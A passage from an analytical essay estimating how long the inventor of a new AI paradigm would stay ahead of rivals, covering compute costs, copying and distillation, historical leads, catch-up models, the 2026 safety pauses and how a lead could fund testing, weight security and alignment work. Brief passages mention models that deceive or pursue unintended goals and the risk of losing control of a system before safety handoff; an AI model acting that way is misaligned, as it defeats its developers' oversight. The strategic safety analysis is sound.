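where $i$ is the money invested, $f_h$ converts money into computation, and $f_a$ converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time, for rich and poor developers alike.

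Suppose the leader spends $100 million, a rival spends $10 million, and the cost of building a given system falls fourfold a year. After 20 months, the rival can build what the leader built at the start. But the leader's next $100 million buys a system that would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the tenfold gap remains. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to discover new abilities, including dangerous ones.

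The value of a tenfold advantage depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending hardly helps with that task. MIT IDE (2026), a research initiative on the digital economy, expects that diminishing returns will let cheaply trained models approach the best ones more generally. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that secret innovations could slow this convergence, but that cheap models would still catch up eventually if developers share some progress.

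For safety, the access effect usually matters more. If a system above some level can help people make a biological weapon, a careless rival that reaches that level is dangerous even if the leader has a better system by then. The leader's advantage helps only if the leader can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where the leader can find flaws before others find them with weaker models, but they warn that in biotechnology attackers may have a large advantage even over a defender with better AI. They therefore treat the months between the leader's discovery and its spread as the time to prepare.

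### Can copying close a tenfold gap?

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up for it by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less computing power more than it helps the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

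Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies will invent faster than richer ones. Poorer companies have good reasons to try risky ideas that save computation, and a failed training run costs them less. But AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so richer companies can test more ideas. Richer companies also pay more, which attracts researchers.

Copying more clearly helps poorer companies, but the leaders can copy them too, especially when the poorer companies publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't simply copy the results they need. Epoch AI also cites a study of ordinary firms in which a 10% rise in research spending by others working on similar technology went with a 2 to 3% rise in a firm's own market value. Market value isn't directly comparable with computing, as Epoch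 AI acknowledges, but an effect of that size gives little reason to think that copying makes up for a tenfold disadvantage.

Training on the leaders' outputs, known as distillation, looks most promising. Going by Anthropic's accusation, MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, roughly 25 times what DeepSeek used to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, since other improvements helped too.

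Epoch AI concludes that poorer companies probably can't close the whole gap, but it calls its evidence limited and says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that conclusion. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) support Epoch's view with data on 809 language models released from 2022 to 2025. They found that higher training compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier. Away from the frontier, developers' own techniques and shared progress mattered more. But all these models belong to an established paradigm, and a new one could change how much performance a given amount of computing produces.

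American export controls on advanced chips are meant to keep the gap open. As of April 2026, Epoch AI thought that the controls and China's weaker chip production were holding Chinese companies back, and that the gap in abilities was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. But Chinese companies could still smuggle chips or rent computing abroad, and China could eventually make enough chips of its own. The controls also did not stop DeepSeek from training a strong model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, that comes to $5.6 million.

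### Methods that work better at large scale

Some inventions help rich developers more than poor ones. To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues use the *compute-equivalent gain*, written $f(C)$. If a developer needs $C$ operations to reach some result with the old method, the new method needs only $C/f(C)$. For many improvements, $f$ is about the same at every scale, but for others it grows with $C$.

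To see why, suppose the old method's loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's as $C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$, leaving out the part of the loss that no training can remove. Then

$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents were 0.08 and 0.10 (made-up values), $f$ would grow as $C^{0.2}$, so a hundred times more computing power would make the new method's advantage about 2.5 times larger.

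Gundlach and colleagues compared small modern transformers with small long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the recurrent networks that were common in language processing before 2017. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The modern transformer's advantage over a version without the improvements made since 2017 stayed about the same at every scale.

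They then extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023, where all the innovations they counted since 2012 gave a combined 3,360-fold gain. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain came from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from choosing a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. At only $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold, less than developers gained from better chips over a similar period.

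The large figure is extrapolated from very small models and is sensitive to the measured exponents. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern: developers found methods suited to large scale because they were working at large scale. Developers short of chips might look for and find methods that suit small budgets.

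If the pattern is real, it affects amateurs much more than close competitors. In the example with invented exponents, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets about 63% of the leader's gain from the new method, while one with a millionth gets about 6%. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that such a method may look unimpressive in a small test. This could delay rivals who read about the method, but it could equally keep the inventor from seeing that it will become dangerous.

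### How much computing an invention takes

Barnett studied how much computing power it takes to invent a method, rather than to use one. He listed 36 innovations behind two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power the original experiments used.

| Innovation | Total operations (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|
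| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to split training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

Researchers limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips, or to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, could have developed about half the innovations. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods in rival countries.

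Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, whatever the leading companies have kept secret and, in many cases, later tests at larger scale. The computation behind new innovations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will require about $10^{24}$ operations, several times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But Barnett expects that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

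His results fit with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers at Google invented the transformer on modest hardware, but its full value appeared only in much larger training runs. A shortage of chips may therefore do little to stop a small group from inventing a new paradigm, but still keep the group from being the first to build a powerful version.

### A paradigm that runs on a gaming card

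Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that computing power may not hold anyone back. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, to come from a new paradigm that learns as the human brain does, rather than from LLMs. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and people learned both farming and rocketry with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and very general way of learning that nobody has found yet.

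Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI of this kind and run it at human level. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s could do that in a little over three weeks at full speed. In the LessWrong comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader puts the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000. At that rate, training Byrnes's system would cost about $13,000.

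At that price, tens of thousands of groups could train one as soon as they knew how. Byrnes also thinks that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. The only way he sees to slow this down is for one group to be far ahead, keep its methods secret, and use its lead for testing. He expects this to gain months at best.

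Byrnes doesn't defend the computing estimate in the post, and he says most AI safety researchers disagree with him. One respondent argues that people will build a weaker, less efficient version first. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and developers would run it in the large data centres they already have. The respondent expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

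The discussion also gives a rough figure of 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime. A thousand times that many would cost about $200 million at the price above, which few organisations could pay. By the affordability formula, the cost would fall to $200,000 in five years at $g=4$, or a little over three at $g=8$. Byrnes responds to this type of objection that he sees no bottleneck that would keep an early version impressive but well short of superintelligence for so long. He thinks existing neuroscience papers would help developers fill the gaps quickly.

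Another commenter notes that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform only about as well, and takes this as a sign that most progress comes from scale. Someone else replies that these designs may all share one limit. The reply seems right because these networks also learn mainly by predicting text, so their results are weak evidence about systems that learn in another way.

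The brain is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show that the first artificial version will be efficient. Early superhuman Go programs trained on thousands of chips. Within about two years of ELF OpenGo's release, KataGo had beaten it with a fiftieth of the computation, an efficiency gain of at least sevenfold a year. If a new paradigm followed this pattern, computing costs would hold rivals back at first, but for less time than a $g$ of 4 would suggest.

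### What would make the brake strong or weak

Computing costs would slow rivals most if even the first dangerous version needed one of the world's largest training runs. Costs would also slow them more if the method's advantage grew steeply with scale and they had to train a new base model from scratch. Costs would slow them least if small versions were already dangerous, or if rivals could add the method to models they already had, as they did with reasoning.

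Even if a model takes a lot of computing power to train, that does little to slow its spread if it takes little to run and someone releases or steals the weights. If running it also takes a lot, rivals without many chips can use only a few copies, although one copy may be enough to do harm.

High computing costs hold back only rivals that are poorer than the inventor. A start-up such as AMI Labs might invent the new paradigm on modest hardware when Google or OpenAI has far more chips available for a large version. The need for computing power would then shorten the start-up's lead, because the start-up would have to wait for money while its richest rivals could start training as soon as they understood the method.

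## How long the inventor of a new paradigm would stay ahead

The inventor of a new AI paradigm could expect a lead of about six months if they published openly, about a year if they released a closed product, and perhaps a year and a half if nothing leaked. These are rough estimates based on the cases since 2012, recent measurements of how quickly AI companies overtake one another, and some guesswork about how a new paradigm would differ from both.

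### The AI cases side by side

| Case | Internal result | Disclosure | First match | First rival deployment | Wide availability | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Perhaps Oct 2019 | May 2020 | Dec 2020 | By Aug 2021 | Mar 2023 | 22 months |
| Superhuman Go | Oct 2015 | Jan 2016 | By Mar 2017 | By Mar 2017 | May 2018 | 17 months |
| Self-taught chess | By Dec 2017 | Dec 2017 | By May 2019 | By May 2019 | By May 2019 | 17 months |
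| AlexNet | By Sep 2012 | Oct 2012 | Nov 2013 | By Dec 2013 | By Dec 2013 | 14 months |
| Transformer | By May 2017 | June 2017 | Nov 2017 | By July 2018 | June 2017 | 14 months |
| ChatGPT | By Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | Possibly before disclosure | Mar 2023 | July 2023 | At least 3½ months |
| DALL-E 2 | By Apr 2022 | Apr 2022 | May 2022 | July 2022 | Aug 2022 | At least 3 months |
| o1-preview | Nov 2023 to Sep 2024 | Sep 2024 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024 | 2 to 12 months |
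| Claude Mythos Preview | By Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 | Apr to July 2026 | Apr to July 2026 | Not by mid-Oct 2026 | At least ½ to 3½ months |

The table leaves out DeepMind's Atari program, which had no clear rival product, and the 2015 diffusion method, which few people tried to improve in its first five years because its pictures were poor.

Outsiders know little about when the last four inventions first worked, so counting from disclosure is fairer. By that measure, the first five leads lasted 13 to 17 months and the last four lasted at most three and a half months.

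Much of the difference comes from what rivals already had. When the lead was long, they had to change their approach or build something new. Oxford and Amsterdam gave up hand-designed features to match AlexNet, and DeepMind had to be convinced that a much larger language model was worth the money. When the lead was short, rivals already had most of the system. Google had LaMDA before ChatGPT came out, Rombach's group had published latent diffusion before DALL-E 2, and DeepSeek had a strong base model to add reasoning to.

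But the dates would explain the difference just as well. Every long lead began before 2021 and every short one ended in 2022 or later, when more companies had money, chips and experienced staff. Nine cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The distinction matters because a new paradigm would resemble the older cases in that rivals would have no suitable base model, but it would resemble the recent ones in that many rivals would be paying attention.

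### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI tracks which language model scores highest on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

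The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the change to fiercer competition, with smaller and more frequent improvements. Some of these improvements may not be real, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *AI #195*.

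Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were four months behind the best models on average between January and May 2026, with a gap of about 8 points. For each day, it took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the best model on the earlier date, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

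In 2026, the lag across 17 benchmarks was roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On both kinds, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. Part of the difference may come from how the tests are run. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. In cyber abilities alone, the lag was 4 to 7 months.

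### Why a place at the top is not a lead in method

A model can lose first place without any rival company catching up. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, which scored half a point higher. Judging by Epoch AI's dates and scores, OpenAI's models held first place for over five months, from June 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them in November, although none of the three OpenAI models led for more than 61 days.

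A rival can learn the method long before it takes first place. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, led the index for a combined 194 days, but DeepSeek had a reasoning model in public use after ten weeks. A careless rival can do harm without the best overall score, so the ten weeks matter more for safety than the 194 days.

The open-weight lags probably underestimate how long the inventor of a new paradigm would stay ahead. Nearly all the developers in the comparison use transformers and similar training methods, so the lags don't include the time a rival would need to learn an unfamiliar approach. They are still a reasonable guide to how quickly rivals would match the next improvement in language models.

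### Adding up the parts

A lead in method is the sum of the steps that must happen before a rival can deploy its own version:

$$L=S+R+B+D$$

Here $L$ is the lead time. $S$ is secrecy, the time from the inventor's internal result until rivals hear of it. $R$ is recognition, the time the fastest rival takes to decide that the idea is worth pursuing. $B$ is rebuilding and training, and $D$ is deployment. The cases give some idea of each:

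- *Secrecy* lasted at least three weeks for the transformer, three months for AlphaGo and perhaps seven months for GPT-3.
- *Recognition* was almost immediate for AlexNet, which Google began copying soon after the contest. It took longer for GPT-3, since DeepMind and Google weren't yet convinced that larger language models would be so useful.
- *Rebuilding and training* took Facebook's Go team at most four months with DeepMind's paper in hand. The University of Washington group built its protein program in under seven months from DeepMind's public hints.
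- *Deployment* came about eight months after the first match for both the transformer and GPT-3. In several other cases the matching system was already a product, so this step took no extra time.

The table below shows estimates based on these figures for three policies. Each entry gives a middle estimate in months, followed by a range that should contain the true value about nine times in ten.

| Step | Open publication | Closed product with visible results | Full secrecy |
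|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, up to a normal announcement date | 1 (0–2) | 5 (2–10) | 5 (2–10) |
| Recognition or, under full secrecy, independent discovery | 1 (0–3) | 1 (0–3) | 6 (1–18) |
| Rebuilding and training | 3 (1–6) | 5 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) |
| Deployment | 1 (0–8) | 1 (0–8) | 1 (0–8) |
| **Lead time** | **6 (3–14)** | **12 (8–22)** | **17 (10–32)** |

Adding up all the lowest or all the highest values would make the ranges too wide, because the steps are unlikely to all go quickly or all go slowly. The totals instead combine the deviations as if they were independent errors. For open publication, the upper limit is

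$$6+\sqrt{1^2+2^2+3^2+7^2}\approx 14$$

Only the six-month figure for independent discovery is a published estimate. The other entries are judgements based on the cases, and another person could reasonably make any of them a month or two longer or shorter.

With *open publication*, rivals can start almost at once and have a description to work from. AlexNet and the transformer each had a 14-month lead, at the top of the range. Today's rivals would probably be faster because they have better software and far more researchers. Five of the six months of lead come after publication, when careless groups have the same information as careful ones.

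With a *closed product*, the inventor gains time mainly by keeping quiet while it builds the product. After release, rivals can see that the method works but have to guess how. GPT-3's lead is at the top of this range, while o1's could have been anywhere from two months to a year. A new paradigm should give a lead of more than two months because rivals would have to train a new base model. However, rivals could use distillation to imitate the product before any of them understands the method.

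*Full secrecy* lasts until someone else has the same idea. The six months in the table are Cottier's estimate of how long another group would have needed to find either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling results without OpenAI's papers. That may be a little low, since DeepMind needed seven months to produce a better model even with the GPT-3 paper available. A rival who found only the scaling results would have known what to build but not yet built it, so the table adds five months for that. If the rival's discovery were itself a finished model, those five months would disappear and the lead would be about 12 months, no longer than with a closed product. A leak by one employee could have the same effect.

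### Two companies with opposite policies

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, promises open publications and open-source software, and LeCun was still attacking critics of open models in November 2026. If AMI Labs invents the new paradigm and keeps its promise, it would probably lead by about six months. It could withhold its most important result, but that would mean abandoning its policy of openness when it mattered most.

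Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is much more secretive. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors, co-founded it in June 2024. NVIDIA, one of its investors, described it in a July 2026 press release as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI's website still had the same wording in October, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* A company that sells nothing before reaching that goal gives rivals no outputs to copy. SSI also says it wants to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

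Even so, some information gets out. StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* quotes Sutskever as saying of the deal with Nvidia, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." Rivals can infer that something worked in a small experiment. SSI needed Nvidia's chips for the larger version, so a richer company that learned the method early might finish a large version first.

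Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI's work was still a mystery, although it had over 50 employees. SSI's investors include Google's parent company, Alphabet, which could easily become a rival. Globes also reported that investors were thought to be pressing SSI for progress towards a product. One investor said that SSI would launch its first language model within days, but Sutskever said nothing. If SSI starts selling a model, its expected lead drops from the figure for full secrecy to the figure for a closed product.

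### When others find it too

How soon someone else makes the same discovery depends on how many people are looking. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 AI laboratories founded in two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product and only slightly more than half had published any code, so outsiders know little about what many of them are trying.

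A simple model shows why numbers matter. Suppose each of $n$ rivals takes a random time to catch up, with an average of $m$ months, and is equally likely to finish in any given week if it hasn't finished already. The chance that one rival is still working after $t$ months is then $e^{-t/m}$. If the rivals are independent, the chance that all of them are still working is

$$\left(e^{-t/m}\right)^n=e^{-nt/m}$$

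This is the formula for a single rival with an average time of $m/n$. If six rivals would each need 12 months on average, the first would therefore arrive after 2 months on average. The chance that at least one arrives within three months is 78%, compared with 22% for a single rival.

With all 29 new laboratories included, the first would catch up in under two weeks, which is absurd. The model allows a lucky rival to finish on the first day, although training a large AI model takes weeks or months. It also treats rivals as independent, even though they read the same papers, buy from the same chip makers and often wait for the same announcement. Rivals can share a mistaken belief too, as DeepMind and Google did about the value of larger language models.

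If $c$ of the $m$ months are the same for everyone and only the rest varies independently, the average time to the first arrival becomes

$$c+\frac{m-c}{n}$$

If 6 of the 12 months are shared, the lead over six rivals is 7 months, compared with 2 if none are shared. With 29 rivals, it is a little over 6 months. Additional rivals shorten the lead a good deal at first, then hardly at all. The three scenarios already describe the fastest of several rivals, so dividing their totals by the number of rivals would count the effect of competition twice.

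Cottier's 90% interval for GPT-3, 1 to 18 months, fits the simple model fairly well. If the delay averages six months, the model gives a one-in-twenty chance that it exceeds 18 months, which matches his upper limit. The model also gives a one-in-twenty chance that the delay is under ten days, while his lower limit is a month. A minimum time for experiments would account for this difference.

Rivals that react to the same news also tend to release their products at about the same time. Claude, Ernie Bot and Bard came out within a week of one another in March 2023. An inventor that planned to speed up its safety work once the first competitor appeared might have only days before the next one.

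Cottier didn't think independent discovery had played much part in the spread of models like GPT-3, because OpenAI published before anyone else made the same discovery. It would matter more for an inventor who stayed silent. Others could take years to rediscover an unfashionable idea, as they did with GCHQ's public-key cryptography, but would probably take months if many groups were already close to it, as with the transformer. World models now have a famous advocate, a well-funded company and a body of published papers, so LeCun should probably expect a lead of months.

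### What could make these estimates wrong

The cases in the table are famous because the techniques worked and spread. The table leaves out any important method that a company has quietly used for five years, or that rivals tried and failed to copy, so it probably makes leads look too short. This bias should be smaller for a dangerous new paradigm, because something that powerful would attract imitators as the famous techniques did, at least once people knew about it.

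Hidden work can also make leads look too long. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 for a year before it told anyone, and Epoch AI notes that the leading companies still don't always release their most capable models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, relaying an Axios report, describes debates at OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to release new models or keep them for internal use. The ranges in the scenarios assume that no competitor already has a working version of the invention. If one does, the lead could be zero, and the inventor might not find out until the competitor launches it.

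OpenAI has the same difficulty. *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also published its progress in *perplexity*, which it considers the closest thing to an IQ for models. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is now the average loss per token when a model predicts text, so lower is better. If every company published this number for the same text, a leader could judge its position much better. But the comparison would leave out a rival whose new system didn't work by predicting text.

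AI systems that do research could change the estimates in either direction. Suppose they double the speed of everyone's engineering but a training run still takes three months. Rebuilding then takes four months instead of five, so the inventor loses only a month. The inventor would lose more if AI agents also sped up the search for the idea itself, which could cut the six months for independent discovery to three or less. Zvi thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue, though he adds that they might not.

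An inventor with much better AI researchers than anyone else could instead pull further ahead. If its work went three times as fast, it could do 18 months of research during a six-month lead. Its rivals would still reach the original invention just as soon, so the public would be safer only if the inventor used the extra research for safety or defence. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system could train on a gaming graphics card, there would be no long training run to slow those rivals down.

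## What an inventor could do with a lead of a few months

An inventor with a lead of six to twelve months has time to test a new system, repair some of its faults and make it harder to steal. Most laws take longer than that to pass, and many researchers think the hardest safety problems would take years. An inventor can also gain more time by stopping or slowing its own progress at the right moment. The leading companies have provided some examples of this since early 2026.

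### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | About four months, February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From September, with no end date given |
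| Anthropic | The start of training for its next large model | At least six weeks, November to January |

OpenAI described its two-week pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and waited for stronger cyber safeguards before making one generally available. That date puts Anthropic about two months ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or up to five and a half months ahead by the stricter comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei thinks the wait probably used up a large part of that lead.

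Each pause stopped only some of the company's work. While the large training run was on hold in November, smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei still called six weeks substantial. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his reason, which was that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

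Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The article still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### How long a leader can stop

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled what happens when a leader halts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower closes the gap $G$ in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount $r$ each month, and copying closes a fixed share $d$ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

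$$T=\frac{1}{d}\ln\left(1+\frac{dG}{r}\right)$$

months. Gan's inputs are $d=0.106$ and $dG/r=4.4$, which give about 16 months. In other words, copying at first contributes 4.4 times as much as the follower's own research. Suppose the gap is 41.5 points and the follower's research closes one point a month. Copying adds 4.4 points in the first month, and at that pace the gap would be gone in under eight months. But once the gap has halved, copying adds only 2.2 points a month, because there is less left to copy. The last stretch depends mostly on the follower's own slow research.

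In the full model, the follower gets more chips and better AI systems over time, which speeds up its research and shortens the 16 months to 12.

The 12 months and the follower's initial six-month lag are both assumptions. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose $d$ and $r$ to reproduce them, so the model provides no evidence that a real leader could stop for a year. It is more useful for showing what would lengthen or shorten the time.

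| Follower, six months behind at the start | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Baseline, mostly copying | 12 |
| Own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 |
| Copying halved | 14.9 |
| Same initial speed, all from its own research | 6 |
| As much computing as the leader, no copying | 4.4 |

Secrecy that halves copying gains the leader about three months. With no copying after the halt, Gan's equations give about 20 months. But secrecy gains nothing against a rival that never relied on copying, and such a rival also catches up much sooner, because its progress doesn't slow as it nears the leader. Just after a new paradigm appears, most rivals would rely on copying, so an inventor could probably keep its lead through a longer pause then than a year later, when rivals have their own research teams.

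The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. In the constant-speed version, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With Gan's inputs, that minimum speed is only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same date and level of ability. The gap still shrinks, so a leader that slows down first has less time left if it later needs to stop.

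### Testing and repair

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Six months of safety work would use up the whole expected lead of an inventor who publishes openly, and half the expected lead of one who sells a closed product.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes testing and repair as a loop. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they see signs that it is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals they didn't intend, they look for the cause, undo as much of the fine-tuning as necessary, and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans.

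The time needed to fix a safety problem depends on how many rounds of repair and testing it takes and how early a stage of development has to be redone. In a planner of the kind LeCun wants, developers could correct a badly written safety rule and test it again within days. If the world model predicted harm poorly, they might have to retrain it, and each attempt could take months. An inventor with a six-month lead might have time to correct safety rules many times but to retrain the world model only once or twice.

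Some faults will also survive any testing of this length, like the weakness in KataGo that took years to come to light.

In November 2026 Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve the abilities of future ones. IANS reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the voluntary promise absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI systems are improving themselves. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months, which is longer than most inventors' leads. A company that waited that long alone could hardly keep its lead, but it would lose little of it if the law imposed the same wait on every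 competitor.

### Securing the weights

Unlike the other options, security work can lengthen the lead as well as use it up. In the six weeks it added, Anthropic planned to protect its weights better and improve its models' alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was adding more than 100. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

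Even a company with years of security work behind it had thousands of vulnerabilities, and a new laboratory would probably have proportionally more. Much of the repair work can be done quickly when AI helps find them. But protection against the most capable governments would take years, according to RAND, so an inventor who starts only after the breakthrough will be too late to get it.

Gan's figures suggest that if six weeks of security work halved what a rival could copy, the leader would gain about twice as much time as it spent. Halving copying would be hard, though, because locked-down computers don't stop a former employee from explaining the method. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its methods as well as its weights.

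### Safety research

Someone also has to know how to correct the faults that testing finds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from present models about what goes wrong.

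If researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous kind, much of what they know about LLMs may not carry over to a new paradigm. In that case, the inventor can begin the most useful research only once the new system works, which is also when the lead starts to run out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the field's best-known pessimists, proposed on the reference site Arbital that an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50% longer to build than a careless one, or at least two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless version takes a year, the minimum is six extra months, which an inventor with a good lead might have. If it takes four years or more, the minimum is two extra years, longer than any AI lead since 2012. Yudkowsky expects the work to be much harder than ordinary engineering because people may not survive a failed first attempt with a sufficiently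 powerful system.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt starts from the time available and asks how to use it. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks the plans by how much political will they need.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
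| C | The leading company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Almost nobody, with a small team inside the company | Little time and limited computing |

The estimated leads of six months for open publication and twelve for a closed product put most inventors in Plan C or at the lower end of Plan B. Under Plan C, the company tries to make its AI systems just trustworthy enough to take over the remaining safety research, a step called *handoff*, rather than solve alignment itself. Greenblatt expects the result to be rough.

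Such a company also has to decide when to use its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends continuing development until the systems are barely capable enough for handoff, and only then pausing. The company would risk losing control of a system before then. The reason to accept that risk is that any months used earlier would not be available for the most important step, making the handoff safe.

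AI systems already do a good deal of research. By Anthropic's own measurement, which relied on ratings by its models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That figure covers work on abilities as well as safety. ABC News reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such tasks are easier to automate, but much safety research consists of deciding what to measure. People would also have to carefully check work done by an AI they don't yet trust.

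Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that even a year or two would be enough with such help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades. He therefore argues that companies should adopt imperfect safety practices early, look for problems and keep revising them, as they do with products. An inventor with a few months has little choice but to work this way. The method suits faults that show up while they are still harmless, but it doesn't help with a fault that first appears in a catastrophe.

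### Giving rivals the safe version

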